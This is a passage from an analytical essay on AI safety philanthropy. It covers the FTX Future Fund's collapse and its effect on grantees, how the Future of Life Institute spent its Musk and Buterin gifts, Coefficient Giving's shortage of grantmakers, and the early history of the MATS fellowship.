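The collapse hurt people who had made plans around grants they had not received. Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, after winning a $158,000 grant. The fund had not paid him when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, and he left the next day. Howcroft found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each. One outside guess is that the fund and its regrantors had committed about $190 million and paid roughly $100 million of it.

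Grantees who had been paid did not know whether they could keep the money. Under American bankruptcy law, the estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, may be able to reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant since mid-August 2022. But the estate also pursued older payments. Effective Ventures, the parent of several effective altruism charities, announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also sought records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The University of Toronto prepared to return a grant of nearly $500,000 in full, as The Logic reported in *U of T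 prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*.

Recipients of small grants were in less danger of being sued. A commenter in *habryka's Quick takes* noted that a court filing on the Effective Ventures settlement described suing many smaller recipients further down the chain as uneconomical. But recipients could not be sure they were safe until the deadline for most new claims passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* warns that some may have agreed to extend the deadline. In the comments, a recipient in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be completely certain. Another gave the whole grant to charity once the deadline had passed.

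Other funders could replace only part of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse who worked in its areas of interest. It gave $753,162 towards individuals' career transition plans, as well as grants to organisations, which it lists separately. But it also temporarily paused most new funding for work on humanity's long-term future, though it still considered urgent requests. The Long-Term Future Fund also had to raise its standards for grants. The loss of one fast funder therefore slowed other funders and affected applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

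### What became of the projects

The team had planned to review the regranting programme more systematically in October 2022 and was estimating how cost-effective its grants were. FTX collapsed a few weeks later.

One team funded by the Future Fund later described its progress in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. It had used the money to develop a statistical method for complex clinical trials. The team made the method's computation about ten million times more efficient, released software and presented the work to American and European drug regulators, who encouraged using the method as a supplementary analysis. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team decided that advanced AI might arrive sooner than it had thought, and switched to AI safety. It studied the internal workings of language models and ways to attack them, and two of its members later did interpretability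 research at Anthropic.

This is a good outcome for AI safety from a grant meant for something else, and it supports the idea of backing capable people early. But it is one case, and teams with good results are the most likely to report them. Parker Whitfill, a commenter on the June update, proposed a stronger test that would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. He also suggested using the random element in the choice of regrantors to learn which kinds of people make better grants. The fund's scores and selection records would have been a good basis for both studies.

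### Whether haste weakened the fund's judgement

The argument against spending a windfall quickly is that good judges of projects are scarcer than money, and a field can't train them as fast as new donors arrive. Funders short of time tend to back whatever other funders have backed, because that feels safer than trusting their own opinion. They favour polished proposals from familiar kinds of organisation over strange but better ideas. As unspent money accumulates, they panic and approve grants they would otherwise reject. Meanwhile, the most promising researchers lose time talking to donors, and nobody records which grants worked.

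There is little sign that the Future Fund panicked. It had said it could grant up to $1 billion in 2022 but had committed only about $160 million by September. It rejected 96% of the applications to its open call, and put off running another because the first was disappointing. It also took longer over difficult cases, even though that meant missing its own target.

The evidence on herding is mixed. Most regrants went to opportunities the team would not otherwise have known about, so giving many people their own budgets seems to have widened the search. But those grants were small, and the staff-led grants, which made up most of the money, went largely to projects the team believed other funders would have supported anyway. Across all its grantmaking, the fund gave $34 million to effective altruism, the movement its founders came from, and $20 million to AI.

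Haste probably did the most harm in the open call. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas of interest. A commenter on the June update argued that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to develop a serious plan. Another commenter, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after applications had closed. People who already knew the field could submit plans they already had. The response is therefore weak evidence that outside founders were unwilling to start such projects. A call that stayed open for six months might have found more of them without slowing any single decision.

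The fund did not simply reward polish, however. Its staff complained that too many applications were vague, and preferred a rough prototype to an abstract description. Leach got his grant without writing a proposal, because a regrantor had read his paper. The record fits a narrower version of the argument, which is that short deadlines favour insiders and that a small staff with a lot of money to move will put most of it into organisations it already knows. It does not show that quick approval led to bad grants, but the main evidence against that is the team's own assessment after four months, which is not strong evidence.

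### Speed, dependence and fraud

The fund's speed did not cause its collapse. A slow fund with the same donor would also have run out of money in November 2022, and the estate could have made the same demands of its recipients. Spending more time on applications would not have revealed anything about FTX either, because grantmakers investigate applicants rather than donors. Effective Ventures commissioned a law firm to examine its links with FTX, which found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.

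Much of the harm could have happened without fraud. If FTX had been an honest company that failed in a crypto crash, Kettnaker would still have lost his grant. The fund depended on one man's fortune, most of it tied to one business, and made promises before it had the cash to keep them. The fraud made matters worse because customers had lost their savings, so recipients faced a moral question as well as a legal one about keeping the money. In May 2022 Peter Wildeford, commenting on Beckstead's post, had asked whether it was wise to put "FTX" in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could damage the whole movement, but nobody from the fund replied.

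Speed did increase the number of people exposed to the fund's collapse. In a few months the fund encouraged hundreds of people to start projects, move or turn down jobs, before it had any record of paying what it promised. A slower funder would have left fewer people without promised money in November, but would also have paid for less work by then. Kettnaker's trouble came partly from slow payment, since the fund had chosen him months before his first bill but had not transferred the money. Deciding quickly and then paying slowly is bad for someone who has to give up a job or a place elsewhere.

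*Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag* argues that the foundation should have obtained assets of its own while FTX was thriving, for instance by selling some FTX shares to other investors in 2021. That would have protected grantees if the company's value fell, but not necessarily against claims from fraud victims. A donor can take the same precaution for a single grant by selling enough shares to cover it before telling the recipient to go ahead. This takes little time once the shares can be sold, and it would partly address the fear that Anthropic money will lead to a repeat of 2022.

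## The Future of Life Institute's two large gifts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that funds research and campaigns on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In 2015 Elon Musk promised it $10 million for AI safety research, and FLI chose recipients for much of that money in less than six months. In 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth, on paper, more than 60 times as much. By the end of that year FLI had converted most of the tokens into cash and ordinary investments, but it has spread the spending over years and was still using the proceeds in 2025.

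### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 FLI held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico, and Musk attended. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) published the announcement of his gift on 15 January. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI issued a call for proposals soon afterwards. Applicants could come from any country. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, expected most of the money to go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

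FLI had chosen the winners by 1 July, when the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant for CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* counts 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total at $7 million, or about $190,000 per project on average. Open Philanthropy also added some money.

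Five and a half months passed between the announcement of the gift and the awards, including the time spent writing the call, waiting for applications and judging them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now takes almost as long to get from its application deadline to its recommendations.

Payment took much longer. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, calls the gift a pledge, and FLI's tax returns suggest that the money came in instalments. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that FLI received only $2.1 million from all donors in 2015, and $10.4 million from 2015 to 2018. FLI spent no more than $3 million in any of those years. Unless Musk sent some of the money directly to universities, researchers received it over about four years. That is normal for research grants, which mostly pay salaries.

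### Selling tokens that few people want to buy

In early 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, owned huge quantities of Shiba Inu and Akita. These are meme tokens, cryptocurrencies that began largely as jokes, and other people had given them to him. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* puts their peak value at about $13 billion and describes how several effective altruists encouraged him to give many of them to charity.

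Values like this are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, but that price comes from much smaller trades. Many tokens trade through a pool that holds both tokens and ordinary money, and a common type of pool sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool contains 1 million tokens and $1 million, so one token costs about $1. Someone who owns another 1 million tokens seems to have $1 million. If they sell them all at once, the pool will hold 2 million tokens, so its money must fall to $500,000, and the seller gets the other $500,000. Someone who sells 10 million tokens gets about $909,000, or 9% of their apparent value. In general, if *r* is the number of tokens for sale divided by the number already in the pool, the seller receives 1/(1 + *r*) of the apparent value.

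A large holder can get a better price by selling gradually, because new buyers arrive between sales, or by paying a trading firm to find buyers elsewhere. Both take time, and the price may fall for other reasons while the holder waits.

FLI did fairly well at selling the tokens it was given. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces figures from the 2021 tax return, lists $665.9 million in non-cash gifts and a loss of $123.6 million on assets sold that year. At the end of 2021 FLI had $78 million in cash and short-term savings, $335 million in securities and $124 million in "other assets", which may have included unsold tokens. A year later it held only $28,400 in digital assets, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*.

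ProPublica's figures show a further $90 million loss on sales in 2022. Some of that probably came from ordinary investments, since share prices also fell that year. Buterin's gift raised between about $450 million, if the whole loss came from tokens, and about $540 million, if none of it did. FLI therefore kept at least two-thirds of the value it had originally recorded.

An Indian Covid relief fund also had tokens to sell. On 12 May 2021 Buterin said he had sent it more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other meme tokens. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports an estimated value of $1.2 billion and suggests the gift may have been the largest donation toward India's crisis, ahead of aid from foreign governments. That estimate was also a paper value. The two charities needed buyers for the same kind of token at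 about the same time, so each one's sales could lower the price for the other.

The Indian fund had a harder choice than FLI. Patients needed help during that wave of infections, but selling quickly would have meant accepting a lower price. FLI had no comparable deadline in 2021, so it could sell slowly.

### Grants in each year since 2021

FLI announced its first programmes in Buterin's name about four months after the gift. CoinDesk (2021) describes fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers working on AI safety, which give each PhD student tuition and up to $40,000 a year for five years. Stipends for a hundred PhD students would cost at most $4 million a year, less than 1% of what the tokens raised.

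The table combines FLI's tax returns with its accounts, including its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025. Figures are in millions of dollars. The third column shows money that went to organisations with overlapping leadership, or to a community foundation that could hold it for later grants.

| Year | Recorded as grants | To related or holding bodies | To other recipients | FLI's total spending, including grants |
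|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| 2022 | 372.7 | At least 187.6 | At most 185.1 | 379.0 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | – | – | 46.2 |

At least half of FLI's unusually large giving total for 2022 stayed with its own leaders. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, which compiles grants from tax returns, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start new organisations. The Lightcone Foundation is separate from the grant programme Lightcone Commons. Cause IQ confirms that the $25 million arrived in 2022.

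Lightcone still held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, according to its own return for that year, which Siviq reproduces. Its only grant that year was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. FLI had sent the same foundation $10 million in 2021, for a purpose described in almost identical words. Some of Buterin's gift may therefore have passed through three charities, and been counted as a grant twice, before it paid for any work.

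Kindora lists a second FLI payment to Lightcone, of $6.5 million. It does not fit the returns for 2022 or 2024, so it must belong to 2023. That left only about $2.7 million for FLI's other recipients that year.

The 2024 figures are easier to interpret. Siviq lists $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk, and $365,000 for collaboration with an AI safety centre at Berkeley. Another $2.5 million went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to named projects. Some grants were unrelated to AI, such as $620,000 for research on the consequences of nuclear war, so the table overstates what FLI gave to AI safety.

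Lightcone also funds some groups directly. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists about $46 million in grants that seem to be from 2023 and 2024, of which $25.3 million went to FLI. The rest included $8 million for the Improve the News Foundation and $10.8 million for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Together, FLI and Lightcone gave less than $20 million to other groups in those two years, not counting money they sent to the community foundation to distribute later.

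### How much FLI paid out in 2025

According to its accounts, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than two and a half times what it spent in 2024. Grants made up $26.7 million of this, and FLI had paid almost all of them by the end of the year, when it owed recipients only $43,000. The remaining $19.5 million went to staff, advertising, professional fees and other costs. In 2026 a critic of slow funders put FLI's payments for 2025 at about $30 million, from an endowment of several hundred million. The $30 million is roughly right for grants but well below FLI's total spending.

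The size of the endowment is less certain. FLI itself had $5.7 million in assets at the end of 2025 and depended on Lightcone, which gave it $45.2 million that year. Kindora shows $174.4 million for Lightcone, probably its total assets, while Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV* shows $78.7 million. Neither figure has a reliable date. Both are well below "several hundred million", although other related organisations may hold more.

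If Lightcone started 2025 with $174.4 million, its payment to FLI alone used about a quarter of its assets. That is far above the 5% minimum annual payout for private foundations, which does not apply to FLI or Lightcone. The complaint about slow spending is therefore much stronger for 2023 and 2024 than for 2025.

### Independence and its price

FLI says it keeps some of the money so that it can remain independent. Its *Finances* page describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment that provides long-term stability. FLI refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. It had earlier taken another $4 million from Musk's foundation, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022).

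An organisation that campaigns against what AI companies are doing has good reason to avoid depending on them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also has few other donors. An older version of its *Finances* page reports only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, though FLI did little fundraising that year.

The size of the reserve this justifies depends on how long FLI expects to need it. At the 2025 rate, its costs apart from grants would total about $195 million over ten years, which is more than Lightcone seems to have. Over three years, they would total less than $60 million. Someone with short timelines would therefore want FLI to give away far more now, while someone who expects a long political campaign might think its reserve is too small.

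Buterin has criticised how FLI uses the money, not how quickly it spends it. In March 2026, he said FLI had moved away from the approach he believed in (CoinDesk, 2026). He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public. But he praised its research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and a "pro-human AI declaration" that attracted support from across the political spectrum.

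His complaint points to a drawback of spending slowly. If FLI had spent the money by 2022, it would have gone to work close to what FLI was doing when Buterin chose it. A large unconditional gift that takes years to spend can last longer than the strategy that attracted the donor, and Buterin has no say in FLI's decisions. FLI's freedom also let it respond to events that nobody could have planned for in 2021, so whether the change was a loss depends on whether Buterin's or FLI's judgement was better.

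### Why the smaller gift moved sooner

Musk's gift had a definite purpose, and the Puerto Rico conference had just brought together many of the people who could do the work. Much of FLI's job was then to publish a call for applications and choose among them. Buterin's gift came without conditions, so FLI first had to decide how to use the money.

The 2021 gift was also far larger than anything FLI had handled. FLI spent $469,000 in 2020, and the tokens it received the next year were worth about 1,400 times as much on paper. At the end of 2021 it had four employees, and its president worked about 15 hours a week. To spend $500 million over five years, FLI would have needed an average annual budget more than 200 times what it spent in 2020.

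The money lasted mainly because FLI decided to treat part of it as an endowment. Lack of staff can't fully explain the delay, because the FTX Future Fund also started with four people and committed $132 million in about four months through large grants and regranting. FLI could have done the same once it had sold its tokens. The need to sell them can't explain the low grants of 2023 and 2024 either, because FLI had almost no tokens left by the end of 2022.

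A donor who wants a large gift to pay for work within a few years can make that a condition. The deadline would need to leave enough time to find good recipients. Otherwise, the charity might meet it by moving the money to another fund.

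## Coefficient Giving and the shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple want to spend faster than FLI, which chose to keep much of its windfall. But Coefficient Giving, which advises them, says it is short of people who can find and judge grants.

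### Commitments from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the funder committed between $40 million and $50 million to technical AI safety research (its own documents give three different figures). Its chief executive called that rate "too slow" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) and gave two main reasons. First, the funder had trouble hiring senior people, and its search for an outside specialist to lead the work had failed. Second, it had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants and was slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful by letting researchers test for dangers that had been theoretical. More staff would have fixed the first problem but not necessarily the second, which was an error of judgement.

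In early 2025 the technical team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified the approval of grants made through it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the team had committed $157 million in more than 200 grants by the end of the year. It had only three grant investigators in November. One of them, Mendel (2025), reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team's headcount and its grants had both roughly tripled in a year, while the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. He concludes that more grantmakers would find more grants of equal quality. That may be right, but the team was judging its own grants, many of them less than a year old. The extra staff also can't explain all of the growth, because the call for proposals, simpler approvals and better AI models arrived in the same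 period.

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. By May Coefficient Giving expected to commit about $1 billion. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, said this figure covered only AI grants from Good Ventures, but a hiring notice from the same month also counted work on biological risks. In early September its president, Emily Oehlsen, published higher figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

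| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety only | $40–50 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by early September |

The funder committed about as much to AI safety in August 2026 as in all of 2025. Oehlsen gave no total for the year to date, so August's $352 million is the most reliable figure for 2026.

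Much of this money will pay for work in later years. The funder approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Large grants like these help explain how commitments grew much faster than staff. The funder made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026.

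Coefficient Giving's work in global health shows that a funder can commit far more money than it has granted. In July 2026 it raised its budget that year for programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $1 billion. By 30 November it had funded 30 grants from this budget, worth $373.4 million in total (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). With a month of the year left, the remaining $627 million was still only pledged and had no named recipient. GiveWell has nearly two decades of experience and works in a field with many large, well-studied charities, whereas AI safety has few organisations of that size.

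### What a grant investigation involves

An investigator reads a proposal, talks to the applicant and to other experts, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. For a large technical grant, Mendel often judges the research while a generalist checks matters such as whether the organisation has a healthy board. Grantmakers also record predictions about what a grant will achieve.

Grantmakers often change the proposal. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says an investigator might ask for a different budget, suggest an extra hire, or make the second half of the money depend on reaching milestones. Mendel gives the example of Jason Gross, a researcher who asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try something more ambitious. The two went on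 to found Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct, and it later raised money from investors. Mendel presumably picked one of his best cases, but a reviewer who could only accept or reject the original request would have missed the larger project.

Investigators also advise existing grantees, help them recruit, and write strategy memos. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than grants.

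In spring 2026 the funder shortened its investigations and removed some approval steps. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Oehlsen's example of the new speed is an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to start an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety. The funder approved it 12 days after the first conversation. In September, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported the institute's plan to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. The approval was almost as quick as some of Fast Grants' decisions, but the institute will take about another year to reach its full planned size.

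### Creating organisations instead of waiting for applications

Muehlhauser says his team wants dozens of projects that nobody is running, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. According to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, such gaps exist mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to support.

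To fill one of these gaps, a grantmaker has to outline a project, recruit a founder and help them get started, and any of these steps can fail after weeks of effort. Renewing a grant to a familiar group takes far less work because the funder already has years of information about the group. Berger says new grantees need much more labour per dollar at first, but that this can be worthwhile if they grow into organisations that use large sums well.

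The value of that later growth depends on when transformative AI arrives. An organisation that starts in 2026 and can use $50 million well in 2028 is a good investment for someone who expects transformative AI in 2035, but may be too late for someone who expects it in 2027. The funder hedges between these views by having most of its AI teams plan for a range of dates, while a separate team under Claire Zabel works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

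Active grantmaking has already displaced some passive grantmaking. In 2024 the governance team opened its first call for proposals, on six subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was listed as open to individuals and organisations anywhere in the world, with a deadline of 25 January 2026. Muehlhauser says the team had to close the call to free staff for finding founders, though he would rather have had enough people to do both. The technical team hoped to reopen its call once it had more staff. Its three investigators had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, according to its recruitment notice, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. Hazell regularly saw plausibly good proposals rejected or left waiting for lack of staff.

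Closing a call mostly hurts people the funder doesn't already know. Someone with a good idea and no contacts would be better off with a slow call than with none. In September 2026 the funder partly restored a way for such people to apply with Project Tailwind, which publishes ideas for new organisations and invites founders to apply. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. It was still open in November, according to Coefficient Giving's updates.

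### How many grantmakers a billion dollars needs

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He put the total at perhaps 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles were included.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, lists 11 funders with the equivalent of about 110 full-time staff on AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. Many of those people presumably manage, recruit or handle contracts, so the figure is compatible with Hazell's count. The digest projects that the 11 funders will give about $1.8 billion in 2026, although the total counts some money twice because some funders give to others. If 30 to 60 people investigated all of those grants, each would be responsible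 for $30 million to $60 million on average.

Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Moving an extra $1 billion a year would take about 33 new grantmakers at $30 million each, or 10 at $100 million each. But the hiring notice from May says that each of the funder's grantmakers on catastrophic risks is responsible for an average of $10 million or more a year. At that rate, the extra $1 billion could require as many as 100 new grantmakers.

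| Grants per person per year | Where the figure comes from | Hires needed for an extra $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Muehlhauser's higher figure for a new hire | 10 |
| $52 million | The technical team's 2025 total, divided by three investigators | 19 |
| $30 million | Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new hire | 33 |
| $10 million | Lower bound on the average in the hiring notice | 100 |

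Grant size probably accounts for much of this range. An investigator who recommends $160 million for one laboratory moves more money than a colleague who finds 50 promising students, but may not do more good. A funder might need only 10 hires if it made bigger grants, but would need many more if it wanted the new staff to create organisations.

Hiring grantmakers also takes time. Applications for the technical team's late 2025 hiring round closed on 24 November, and the team hoped to make offers in February. With a notice period and some training, the new staff might have begun recommending large grants in the summer, more than half a year after applying.

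The funder also struggles to fill its posts. Muehlhauser says it routinely hires fewer people than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline by a week because too few people had applied. When Mendel got his offer, he learned he was the only candidate still under consideration. He thinks the main difficulty is that the funder wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them prefer to do research.

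Pay is another obstacle. The technical team advertised starting salaries of up to about $287,000, with more for exceptional candidates, while some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company. Berger won't match those offers, though he is considering some raises. If a good grantmaker really moves $30 million to $100 million a year, a salary of $1 million would add only 1–3% to the cost of the grants. The stronger reasons for restraint are that other non-profits might have to raise their pay too, and that high salaries could attract people who care less about the work. The funder has lowered its hiring standards only slightly, because it fears that lowering them further would do lasting harm. Mendel concedes that it may have struck the wrong balance.

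### Whether known organisations could take more money

Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. A commenter whom others called Scott, almost certainly the blogger Scott Alexander, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to SFF's temporary panels, which sometimes include him and move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of investigation. He argued that if these panels judge well, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that if the work is too hard for temporary staff, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

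Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still lack money for several reasons:

- It may want a wider range of donors, and money from other sources is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but less productively than the funder's other options.
- It may have become able to use more since its last grant, and the funder can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to do.
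- It may already have won a large grant that outsiders haven't heard about.

He added that SFF's grantmakers mostly respond to applications, while many of his new staff would develop strategy and look for founders, which takes more time and knowledge. Private information also made him doubt some of SFF's choices, and he wondered whether its grantmakers would have decided differently with more time.

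Only the third and fourth reasons describe a shortage of grantmakers. More staff at Coefficient Giving could clear a queue but would not give an organisation a second large donor. The second reason is a disagreement about how good a grant has to be. A donor who thinks there are only two years left to do useful work should probably accept a lower standard than one who can save the money for something better.

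Alexander's examples would absorb $50 million, only 5% of a billion. Established groups can grow only as fast as they can hire, so his argument is stronger for money given in the next few months than for the much larger sums donors may soon have.

Later events partly support his view. The large awards for Redwood and Epoch AI went to organisations the funder already knew well, and Epoch's was more than double what the funder had given it over the previous four years. By September, Alexander was telling Astral Codex Ten's readers that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered", though some partisan groups and political candidates still needed small donors. The funder had sped up in a few months, mainly by encouraging its grantees to plan for more, making larger grants and simplifying approvals. It still says staff time is the main limit on its work. That is most plausible for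 projects that have no founder yet, because there is no existing organisation whose grant it can renew.

### Dependence on one donor

Early in 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* imply that Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total and will provide about 56% in 2026, as Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give more. These shares are approximate because of the double counting.

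A single mistake by a dominant funder can slow the whole field. When Open Philanthropy underspent on technical research in 2024, few others could make up the difference. Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller fund with several donors, had been making its own grants in that area.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from a single donor such as Good Ventures. If a group accepts at most a share *s* of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere allows it to take *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars more from Good Ventures. That is $1 at a limit of 50% and 67 cents at 40%. Suppose a group with a $4 million budget, half of it from Good Ventures, wants to grow to $10 million without exceeding a 50% limit. It has to raise another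 $3 million elsewhere before it can take the full $3 million extra from Good Ventures, however quickly Coefficient Giving approves the grant.

Good Ventures won't support some other work. Coefficient Giving gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Groups trying to influence governments also benefit from donors who suit their setting, such as European donors for work in Europe. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It made this estimate in an appeal for donors and didn't show the calculation, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. But the basic point is sound, because the first dollar for a good project that Good Ventures won't fund is likely to do more than another dollar for one it already supports.

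### Who becomes a grantmaker

Alexander also complained that organisations ask for help and then turn away thousands of capable applicants. Hazell had told him that the scarcest people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser didn't fully agree. He said generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and that several such hires had moved a lot of money within 18 months. But he added that a team needs experienced managers before it can take on many recent graduates. A reader then pointed out that the hires he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

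Another critic, who had run an AI policy group that depended on donors in this field, looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. He thinks this insularity explains why the funders rely on informal judgement instead of written scoring criteria like those he had used to award public money for homelessness services. Scoring works best when results are easy to count, such as the number of people housed. He admits that AI policy work gives little feedback of this kind, but argues that written criteria would at least make grantmakers' priorities clear to applicants.

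A commenter on Hazell's account of the job proposed hiring experienced grantmakers from neighbouring fields and teaching them about AI safety. Another participant thought this was reasonable, but said that active grantmaking depends more on knowing the field. The funder could still have newcomers handle budgets, boards and routine renewals, leaving its specialists more time to look for founders. Mendel shares large investigations with a generalist, which suggests that the work can be divided this way.

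Some of Mendel's readers worried more about technical understanding. One argued that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers didn't understand the hardest problems in alignment well, and so missed projects that experienced researchers valued. He had sent the funder about ten names. Many of these people didn't want to give up their research or other work, but would consider regranting part-time. Berger doubts that regranting saves labour, because moving grantmakers from his payroll to someone else's doesn't make them more efficient. This is a fair objection to paying another organisation's full-time staff, but it doesn't apply to researchers who would never take a grantmaking job. With them, more people would be looking for projects to fund, though some would probably be inactive, as many of the FTX Future Fund's regrantors were.

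### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Coefficient Giving could start by counting how often each of Muehlhauser's reasons applies. For every good organisation with a funding gap, it could record whether the group was waiting for an investigation, wanted other donors, or fell below the standard. If most were waiting, more grantmakers would release money quickly. If most wanted other donors, recruiting independent funders would be better. One commenter suggested sharing this information with SFF, which would also help SFF's temporary grantmakers avoid mistakes.

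The funder could test how much investigation a grant needs by comparing how often grants met grantmakers' recorded predictions before and after it shortened its process in spring 2026. It would have to compare similar grants, since staff can move fastest on clearly good ones. A better test would be to randomly assign some borderline proposals to a short or a long investigation. If both groups did equally well, part of the shortage would have come from the funder's own procedures.

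After two years, outside reviewers could also judge the projects chosen by SFF's temporary grantmakers and by Coefficient Giving's permanent staff, without knowing who chose which. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 can't wait for that result, but the funder could tally the reasons for funding gaps within weeks.

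## MATS and the time it takes to train people and build organisations

AI safety is short of researchers as well as grantmakers, especially researchers experienced enough to lead a team. Donors can help produce more of them through capacity-building, which is spending that enables more work to be done in the future. The best-documented example is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers for about three months.

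### From five fellows to 120

Berger says that in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave a first $250,000 to the Stanford University student project that later became MATS. The first MATS cohort ran in the winter of 2021–22, with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's grant records suggest that the funding started later. They list three grants to MATS totalling $195,000, apparently for that first cohort, and refer to earlier support in May 2021. The gap between the first funding and the first cohort was therefore either more than two years or less than one.

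The later figures below come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and from its post on how it chooses mentors.

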